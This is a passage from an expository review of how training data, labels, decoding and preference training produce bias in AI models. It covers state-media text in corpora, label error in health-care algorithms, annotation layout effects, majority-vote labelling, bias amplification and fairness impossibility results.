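*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined correlational studies with an experiment. The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, for long passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

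The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics from similar dates, or ordinary text from CulturaX. They then asked each model questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but had a smaller effect. Because the researchers controlled the added text, the experiment shows that the content of training data can change a model's political answers.

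The experiment does not show how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to shift. The new documents also came late in training, and the CLIP experiments suggest that late data can have a disproportionate effect on some kinds of bias. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but could not retrain a commercial model with and without state media.

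For commercial models, the researchers compared answers to the same questions in different languages. Human judges found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version of a question more favourable to the Chinese government in 75 percent of comparisons about China, and in about 50 percent of comparisons on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more favourable models tended to be to the government when answering in the local language. This correlation could partly reflect cultural differences. The researchers repeated their audits on newer commercial models and report the same pattern.

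Changing the mixture weights would do little to correct this kind of bias. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so giving those sites less weight would leave most of the copied text untouched. A filter that recognises the copied passages could remove more of it. But Waight and colleagues point out that states also censor criticism, and reweighting cannot restore text that censorship has kept off the web.

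### Changing a small corpus before training

Because retraining a large language model on many versions of its corpus is very expensive, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used small models in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. Their training corpus of about 100 million words includes children's books, transcribed speech and Wikipedia. Training one model takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias by how often a model scored a stereotyped sentence higher than an alternative that reversed the stereotype.

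The experiments changed the corpus before training. In one, the researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term. Male terms had been twice as common as female ones, and the copies made them equal while enlarging the corpus by 59 percent. Bias fell clearly, but it fell only slightly when the team duplicated the same number of random sentences as a control. The main effect therefore came from reversing the genders, not from repetition.

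In another experiment, the researchers removed every sentence that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful, about 3.4 percent of the corpus. This significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed the model's language ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed language ability by a similar amount but reduced bias less. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model added biases of its own.

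These controls make the study good causal evidence, and they help explain what weights can do. Removing toxic sentences is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Reversing genders does more than weights can, because it creates new sentences. For example, a script can add a sentence about a female pilot to a corpus that has none.

Several other methods of reducing bias affected the small models much as they affected BERT, which gives some reason to expect similar results in models like BERT. However, BERT and these small models learn mainly by filling in missing words and are not chatbots, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend checking promising methods on larger models. Tests based on preferences between sentences also correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks.

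### What a population-weighted corpus would need

None of these studies gave survey weighting a fair test, because none matched a corpus to a real population. The developers weighted for capability, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced genders and occupations, and the other experiments added, removed or rewrote text. A defender of premise 3 could therefore point out that these results cannot show that population weights would fail, but the results do not support the premise either.

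An experiment that could support this claim would need a specific population with known totals for traits such as age, region and education, and a record of the same traits for each writer. Researchers could ask Dutch adults to donate their writing and report these traits in a questionnaire. People who publish nothing online could contribute letters or recorded speech.

The researchers would then have to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each word. If one donor supplies 100,000 words and another 1,000, weighting every word equally gives the first donor a hundred times the influence. Giving both donors equal influence means discarding most of the first one's writing or repeating the second one's, and heavy repetition has its own drawbacks.

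Because weighting repeats some donors' text, the experiment would need a control like those in the BabyLM study. One group of models would train on the unweighted corpus and a second on the corpus with population weights. A third would use the same weights, shuffled at random among the donors. The second and third groups would have similar amounts of repetition, so a difference between them would show the effect of matching the population. If 10,000 donors each supplied 10,000 words, the corpus would have 100 million words. Training four models in each group would take about 360 hours on a graphics processor, less than a single training run of BERT.

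Finally, the researchers would have to test each kind of bias separately. They could measure prediction error on new writing from each group, compare the opinions expressed in the models' output with those in a random-sample survey of the same population, and check for associations between groups and roles. Population weights might well improve the first two results and leave the third unchanged. If most Dutch adults write about nurses as women, a corpus that represents their writing accurately will contain that association.

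## When the labels are wrong for some groups

A hospital can collect records from every kind of patient and weight them to match the population, but a model trained on those records will still learn any mistakes in them. Premise 5 is that labels record what developers want to predict, and do so equally well for everyone. It fails when labels contain measurement error, which is the difference between a recorded value and the true one.

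Sometimes the error is equal across groups. Suppose medical records miss 40 percent of the people who need treatment in every group. True rates of 30 and 20 percent then appear as 18 and 12 percent. A model trained on these records will understate need everywhere, but it will still correctly show one group's rate as one and a half times the other's. Equal error can do more harm when it runs in both directions. If clerks mislabel 10 percent of the people who need treatment and 10 percent of those who don't, a true rate of 50 percent stays at 50, but a true rate of 5 percent becomes 14.

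Error can also differ by group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, so the readings have a systematic racial bias.

A proxy label measures something other than what we want to know. For example, a hospital's accounts may be completely accurate and still be a poor guide to how ill each patient is.

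### Two groups with equal need

Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups, A and B, need treatment. Medical records include every case in group A but only 60 percent of cases in group B, perhaps because people in group B see doctors less often. A researcher draws 1,000 people at random from each group. The dataset is balanced, and it is representative of each group for age, sex and anything else the records state correctly.

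| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who need treatment | 200 | 200 |
| People whose records show the need | 200 | 120 |
| Rate a model learns | 20% | 12% |

With 1,000 people, the margin of error for group B is about 2 points, so the researcher would conclude that the rate is between 10 and 14 percent. With 100,000 people, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, and the researcher becomes almost certain of a figure that is 8 points too low. Recording everyone in group B would still give 12 percent.

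Weighting group B does not help. A weight of 5, for example, turns 120 recorded cases among 1,000 people into 600 among 5,000, which is still 12 percent. The researcher could restore the true rate by giving recorded cases a weight of 200 ÷ 120 = 1.67 and everyone else in the group a weight of 800 ÷ 880 = 0.91. But calculating those weights requires the true rate, which the researcher is trying to find.

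The records alone cannot supply it, because

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases recorded

A recorded rate of 12 percent is equally consistent with a true rate of 20 percent with 60 percent of cases recorded, 15 percent with 80 percent recorded, and 12 percent with every case recorded. Nobody looking only at the data can tell whether group B has less need or worse records.

*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) shows how extra assumptions can partly solve this problem. Its method assumes that recorded cases are real, that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition in either group, and that within a group every true case is equally likely to be recorded. Suppose that, among people with the same symptoms, records show a need for treatment in 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Under these assumptions, a true case in group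 B is 60 percent as likely to be recorded as one in group A. If the overall recorded rates are 20 percent in group A and 12 percent in group B, dividing 12 by 0.6 gives 20, so the two groups have the same true rate.

The method gives only the ratio of the groups' true rates. If group A's records also miss half of all cases, both true rates are 40 percent. The ratio also depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the records. If the symptoms usually have a harmless cause in group B, the method will overestimate that group's need.

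### What a model does with the wrong labels

A model that can tell the groups apart will learn 20 percent for group A and 12 percent for group B, whatever their shares of the training data. If it cannot tell them apart, it will learn a single average. With group B at 10 percent of the data, that average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 12 = 19.2 percent. With equal numbers from each group, it is 16 percent, so balancing the data moves the model's estimate further from the true rate for both groups.

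*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25 percent of one group's positive cases as negative in medical image datasets, then compared models trained on the altered labels with models trained on the originals. All the tests used the original labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more in datasets where the groups were easy to distinguish. It fell only a little where they were hard to distinguish, because the model could learn from the other group what disease looks like.

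Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of wrong labels and missing people on seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and skin conditions. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's training records, or changed some or all of its positive labels to negative, without changing the test data. They conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation and that label bias does more harm, particularly when other features reveal a person's group.

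That conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which fault is worse in general, because removing half of a group's records and changing half of its positive labels aren't equal amounts of the two faults. The results also rest on the assumption that the original labels are true. One of the datasets concerns reoffending, and crime records can overstate offending in the neighbourhoods that police watch most closely.

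### Health-care costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a harmful proxy label comes from American health care. Many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

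The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same predicted costs.

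Measured against its label, which was cost, the software had almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the hospital system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and child care, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

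To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same patients and features. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
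| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, though the mix of training data stayed the same. More records from Black patients would probably have helped the cost model predict their spending more precisely, but that spending would still have been low for their level of illness.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used the same data and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction.

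This is very strong evidence against premise 5, although the new label is also imperfect. A count of chronic illnesses includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so people who see doctors less often may still appear healthier than they are. The choice of label also involves a judgment about what the programme is for. If its purpose is to save money, predicting cost is reasonable, and the cost model did capture more of the spending.

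Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for a way to compare labels before training a full model. They took 1,024 patient records, 3 percent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. For each possible label, they estimated how many records a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each racial group. The estimates for the two groups differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the researchers used total cost to define high-risk patients, but showed no significant difference when they used chronic illnesses.

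Their test, run on a small sample, therefore picked the same label that Obermeyer and colleagues had preferred. But it measures only whether high-risk Black and White patients resemble each other, so an inaccurate label could pass if it missed the same kinds of illness in both groups. The method can also choose only among labels already recorded.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same software to examine how a flawed label affects which features a model should use. Distance from the nearest clinic, for example, may help a model predict spending because people who live far away get less care. A model that uses distance would rank those people below equally ill patients who live nearby, so predicting cost more accurately could make the model worse at identifying who needs care.

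### How the labelling task changes the answers

Cost and illness are facts that someone could check, but many labels are opinions that developers collect from paid workers, and those opinions depend partly on how the developers ask.

The earlier example of people marking tweets for hate speech and offensive language on one screen or two comes from a larger experiment. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American labellers to five versions of the task. Every version used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet.

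| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The researchers then trained models on the labels from each version. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2 percent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. It did worst even when the test labels also came from the one-screen version. The hate speech models did not show this pattern.

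Recruiting a more diverse group would not have removed the effect of the layout, because the new labellers would have seen the same screens. The experiment cannot show which layout is right, because nobody knows the true share of offensive tweets. The percentages are averages over all tweets, so they don't show whether the layout matters more for tweets about some groups than others.

Using language models as labellers does not avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked 18.6 percent of a set of tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8 percent of the same tweets. Presenting tweets in batches lowered the share marked offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Batching raised the share marked as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so developers cannot apply one standard correction.

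The order of the items can matter too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one labeller, after scoring several very subjective texts in a row, tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. One person's impression is weak evidence, but *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured a change over time. One of its two labellers marked 5.6 percent of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10 percent in another batch, judged on a different day. The items were in random order, so this drift affected all types of item about equally. If a labeller instead judged all the posts about one group on one day and all the posts about another the next day, drift could look like a difference between the groups.

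### A fair panel can outvote a minority

Developers often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority answer. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the population, and 80 percent of its members find a post offensive, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Then 24 percent of the whole population (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10) finds it offensive.

A panel of five with the same proportions as the population has one member of the minority. The chance that at least three of the five call the post offensive is about 4 percent, and it falls towards zero on larger panels with the same proportions. The panel represents the population's opinions accurately, but the vote discards most of that information. The training label will almost always be "not offensive", and a model trained on it will learn nothing from the minority's objection.

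Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of how different demographic groups judge safety with a model trained on majority votes. For most groups, it found patterns that identified items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, concludes that majority votes typically favour a Western, white and male point of view. This applies to panels with many white Western men, but any group can be outnumbered on a panel.

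*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels was 80 percent accurate on posts where the labellers agreed and 58 percent accurate on posts where they disagreed. On the disputed posts, 29 percent of its predictions matched a labeller in the minority.

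Training on the labellers' split instead, such as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive, did not raise accuracy on disputed posts. That test is hard on this method, because the majority label still counted as the correct answer. Training on the split did make the model less confident when it confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones, and its average confidence in those errors fell from 71 to 65 percent. The dataset doesn't record the labellers' backgrounds, so the outvoted person may have belonged to any group or simply misread the post.

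Keeping the split preserves the information, but developers still have to decide how to use it. The example post offends 24 percent of the public and 80 percent of the minority. A website could reasonably use either figure to decide whether to hide the post, and better sampling cannot determine which one it should use.

### When more diverse labellers help

Defenders of diverse data can reply that the choice of labellers is sometimes the source of the error. If the aim is to predict what a population finds offensive, and the labellers are less easily offended than that population, then recruiting different labellers is the right remedy.

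Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this reply in a simulation based on the tweets from the layout experiment. They imagined a population in which half the people notice offence more readily than the other half. If 70 percent of the more sensitive half and 30 percent of the less sensitive half would call a tweet offensive, the true figure is 50 percent. With three sensitive labellers and six less sensitive ones, the expected figure is 43 percent. Counting each sensitive labeller's answer twice, as a survey weight would, raises it to 50 percent.

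Models trained on unbalanced groups of labellers were less accurate at predicting the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types of labeller became more different. Repeating the labels from the under-represented type removed almost all of this extra error. The models' yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, since a shift from 70 to 63 percent does not alter the answer. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction did not help overall, though it showed signs of helping on the most ambiguous tweets.

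This is good evidence that weights can correct for who does the judging, but the simulation made the task easy. The researchers created the two types, knew how common each was, and gave everyone of the same type the same tendencies. In practice, developers have to guess which traits predict people's judgments.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, found that choosing annotators by a plausibly relevant trait may not change the ratings. They recruited 104 people to rate the harm in 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Half had relevant personal experience, such as being a migrant. That half felt the posts had more to do with their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other half's.

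Changing the task had a clearer effect. Some labellers first talked to a language model about their experiences and could reread a summary of the conversation as they worked. They rated 17.3 percent of the posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5 percent among those who went straight to labelling. The conversation may have made them more aware of harm, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect of personal experience, but it suggests that recruiting people from a group is not a reliable way to get that group's knowledge into the labels.

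### Finding and correcting label errors

Survey researchers have three main ways to deal with measurement error, and all three can be used on training data. The cheapest is pretesting, or trying out the questions on a few people before the main survey. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar routine from the social sciences, in which researchers write definitions, train the labellers in a pilot round, revise whatever confuses them, and have several people label the same items independently. The paper examined machine-learning studies that classified tweets and found that the studies varied widely in how many of these steps they reported.

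In the layout experiment, a large enough pretest would have revealed the seven-point difference between one screen and two before anyone labelled the full dataset. Choosing two screens would have improved the offensive-language model by 2 or 3 points. But a pretest can only show that two versions of a task produce different labels. Developers need other evidence to decide which labels are closer to the truth.

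Repeated measurement separates the sources of disagreement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as

label = truth + difficulty of the item + labeller's usual tendency + momentary noise

If several people label the same items, researchers can see which items are difficult and which labellers are unusually strict. They can also have one person label the same item twice to see how much that person's judgement varies from one moment to the next. This variation can be large. When the two labellers in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* unknowingly judged 80 items again, one gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67.

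Chew and colleagues applied their model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had labelled whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, then reviewed the answers two months later. Differences between items caused more error than differences between labellers or between rounds, and the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. On such a task, clearer items or instructions would probably help more than new labellers. The nine-fold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the same labels to decide which items were ambiguous and which answers were wrong.

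Repeating a measurement cannot reveal an error that every measurement shares. A second clerk who reads group B's incomplete medical records will also find that 12 percent of people need treatment. For this kind of error, researchers need a validation subsample, a small random part of the data that they measure again by a better method.

Suppose doctors examine 440 randomly chosen people from group B whose records show no need for treatment, and find that 40 of them, or 9.1 percent, do need it. If every recorded case is real, then

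true rate = recorded rate + share with no recorded need × rate of need among them = 12 + 0.88 × 9.1 = 20 percent

The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so 440 examinations are enough to show that 12 percent is far too low. Another 100,000 records could not show this. The examinations also show what kinds of people the records miss, and developers can use this information to correct the training labels or choose a better label.

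Test data need the same check, because a model that has learned the 12 percent figure will look accurate on a test set with the same missing cases. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) raises this problem with research on whether models miss disease in chest X-rays more often for some groups. In that research, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared some of one dataset's labels with labels made by radiologists, the score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With that much error, a difference between groups could come from the model, the labels or both.

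The evidence that better labels improve a model is strongest for the health-care software, whose manufacturer already had diagnoses for every patient. There is less evidence on using a small validation subsample to correct a whole training set. Labels that record opinions also can't be checked against a medical examination. A developer could still ask a random sample of the target population to label a few hundred of the same posts, using a carefully tested questionnaire, and compare their answers with the paid labellers'.

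## When the training objective produces the bias

A model can add bias of its own even when its training data represents the target population accurately and every label is true. Training pushes the model towards a good score on its objective, and it can often score better by departing from the proportions in the data. This contradicts Premise 6, under which the model would pass on those proportions and add no bias.

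### How 60–40 becomes 100–0

Suppose 60 percent of the managers in a dataset are women, and a model has to guess a manager's sex with no other information. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right 60 percent of the time. If it guesses "woman" at random 60 percent of the time, to match the data, it will be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. An objective that counts correct answers therefore favours a model that always guesses "woman", even though 40 percent of the managers are men.

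Language models have a different objective in pretraining, one that gives the best score for putting the probability at 60 percent. The proportions can still change in decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. A setting called temperature, T, controls this step:

chance of giving an answer ∝ (model's probability for that answer)^(1/T)

When the temperature T is 1, the model outputs "woman" 60 percent of the time. When T is 0.5, each answer's probability is squared and rescaled, so the share rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) = 69 percent. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent because the model almost always gives the likeliest answer. Decoding happens after training, but users see only the decoded answers.

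Bias amplification occurs when the gap between groups is wider in a model's predictions than in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this definition to the automated scoring of English language learners. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured amplification in a model that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67 percent of the training photographs of cooking and 84 percent of the model's predictions. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across all activities and 7 points for those in which one sex already made up at least 70 percent of the training examples.

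Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that did not change the training data. They adjusted the predictions for a whole batch of photographs, aiming to keep each activity's sex ratio within 5 points of the ratio in the training data. This reduced average amplification by 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the share of women among predicted cooks fell only to 80 percent.

More recent results come from other kinds of model. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a simple statistical model trained on criminal records enlarged the racial disparity in those records by about 21 percent. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank at each step and by default keeps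 the proposals with the highest probabilities. If "he" is more likely than "she", the program discards "she" more often, even when it draws its proposals at random. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would lower a 40 percent chance of "she" to 22 percent.

LLaDA's default rule also tends to fill in words that suggest a man before it reaches the first pronoun. Together, the two effects can reverse the model's estimate. For stories about a manager, LLaDA gave a 66 percent probability to a female protagonist, but only 21 percent of the finished stories had one. Speeding up generation by filling four blanks per step instead of one also raised the share of male protagonists from 55 to 80 percent on prompts where the model's probabilities were close to even.

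Decoding does not always have such a large effect. Che and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and found that always choosing the most likely word raised the share of women only from 78.6 to 81.7 percent. These figures are averages across occupations, so larger shifts in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out.

Raising the temperature does not reliably reduce bias. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random digit, always answered 7 at a temperature of zero and still did so about 40 percent of the time at 1.5. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found noticeably less bias in simulated sentencing decisions at a temperature of 1 than at zero. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, no single temperature minimised bias for every model.

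### Fairness tests that cannot all pass

Even a model that reproduces its data faithfully can fail a reasonable test of fairness, because such tests can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied with figures, also accurate, showing that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races.

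Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Three of the quantities in the dispute are the base rate (the share of a group who reoffend), the predictive value (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend) and the miss rate (the share of reoffenders rated low-risk). Together they fix a fourth, the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk:

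false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 80 percent and a miss rate of 25 percent in both groups, but the base rate is 40 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Making group B twice as large as group A shows why their false positive rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
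| People | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (20%) |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 75 | 75 |
| Predictive value | 300 ÷ 375 = 80% | 300 ÷ 375 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 75 ÷ 600 = 12.5% | 75 ÷ 1,600 = 4.7% |

The tool makes the same number of mistakes in each group, but group A has 600 non-reoffenders and group B has 1,600. A developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 12.5 percent by wrongly rating 200 of its members high-risk instead of 75. The predictive value of a high-risk rating in group B would then fall to 60 percent, so the rating would mean different things in the two groups. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

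Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

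p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. This applies to any method of scoring, including human judgment.

Balancing the training data does not help, because adding records from a group does not change how often its members reoffend. New information about each person can reduce the conflict by bringing predictions closer to perfect. Better labels can also help if the recorded base rates are wrong. For example, arrest records may exaggerate the difference in reoffending rates between two groups, but correcting them would remove the conflict only if the true rates were equal.

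Some researchers think the practical conflict is smaller than the theorems suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets in which many models nearly met several criteria once the researchers allowed small differences between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that two of the criteria can be compatible when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. These replies matter most when base rates are close or predictions are very accurate, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only in such cases.

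### Should a model mirror an unequal world?

Accurate data can describe a world that many people consider unjust. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites official figures showing that women make up 87 percent of registered nurses and 31 percent of chief executives in the United States.

One position is that a model should mirror such facts. Someone planning a recruitment campaign needs to know who works in a profession now, and a model that showed women as half of all chief executives could lead people to think that women were no longer underrepresented. Zhao and colleagues' remedy fits this position because it uses the ratios in the training data as its target.

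The opposite position is that a model should not repeat an inequality just because it is real. Past exclusion helped produce today's figures, and pictures and stories that repeat them may discourage people from entering a profession. A story about a male nurse is also not an error, because a fictional character is not an estimate of anything. Researchers who balanced occupation and gender in CLIP's training data followed this reasoning.

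*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model trained on an unbiased label can still make different predictions, on average, for male- and female-presenting versions of the same applicant. The paper uses this average difference as its measure of bias. The difference could arise, for example, if the true outcome is more common among men, because signs of an applicant's sex would then help the model predict it.

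Developers can build either position into a model. Che and colleagues designed a decoding method that chooses the protagonist's gender before the model writes anything else. Its "faithful" mode draws the gender from the model's probabilities, and its "fair" mode gives women and men equal chances. The fair mode came within 1.4 points of an even split, so deciding which split to aim for is the harder problem.

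Gupta and Brown compared images from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with both standards. Women are 9 percent of pilots in the official figures, and the three older versions showed women in 12 to 20 percent of their pictures of pilots, which is too many by the first standard but too few by the second. Women are 48 percent of scientists but appeared in only 1 to 18 percent of the pictures of scientists, which is too few by both standards. Gupta and Brown did not compare the pictures with the training images, so their results cannot separate amplification from skewed data.

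Sampling theory cannot determine which of the two positions is right. It can measure how far an estimate is from a stated quantity in a stated population, such as the share of nurses who are women, but no population can be sampled to find what share of invented nurses ought to be women. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes statistical bias, which is a departure from the truth, from "political bias", which usually means a departure from neutrality, a term with no agreed definition.

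The case for mirroring is strongest when a user asks a factual question and weakest when a model generates a fictional person. Supporters of either position have reason to object to amplification because it makes the output less accurate and, when it enlarges a majority's share, less equal.

### How preference training handles disagreement

Preference training, of which RLHF is the best-known form, relies on a reward model, which learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The standard formula linking scores to choices is

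chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

Each answer has a single score, whoever is judging it. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the formula fits their choices when A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. Training the language model on these scores can then turn a modest majority into near unanimity. With nothing to restrain it, the language model would learn to give answer A every time. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in theory the result is

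new share of an answer ∝ original share × e^(score ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, a β of 1 produces a 60–40 split, which matches the raters. A β of 0.1 produces 98–2 from exactly the same ratings.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how a reward model behaves when raters disagree for reasons the data doesn't record. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the money.

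Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, yet 80 percent of raters vote against it. This can happen even if the raters represent the users perfectly, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. Ranking by Borda count and ranking by average benefit give the same result in some cases, such as when people's opinions are spread in the same way around every answer. But taking the strength of preferences into account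 could give a few people with extreme views too much influence.

They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. In a test on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The proposed model, when used to avoid answers with a poor worst-case score, preferred the harmful answer for 13 percent. The test covered disagreement between two rating goals, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreement between social groups.

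### Varied raters and similar answers

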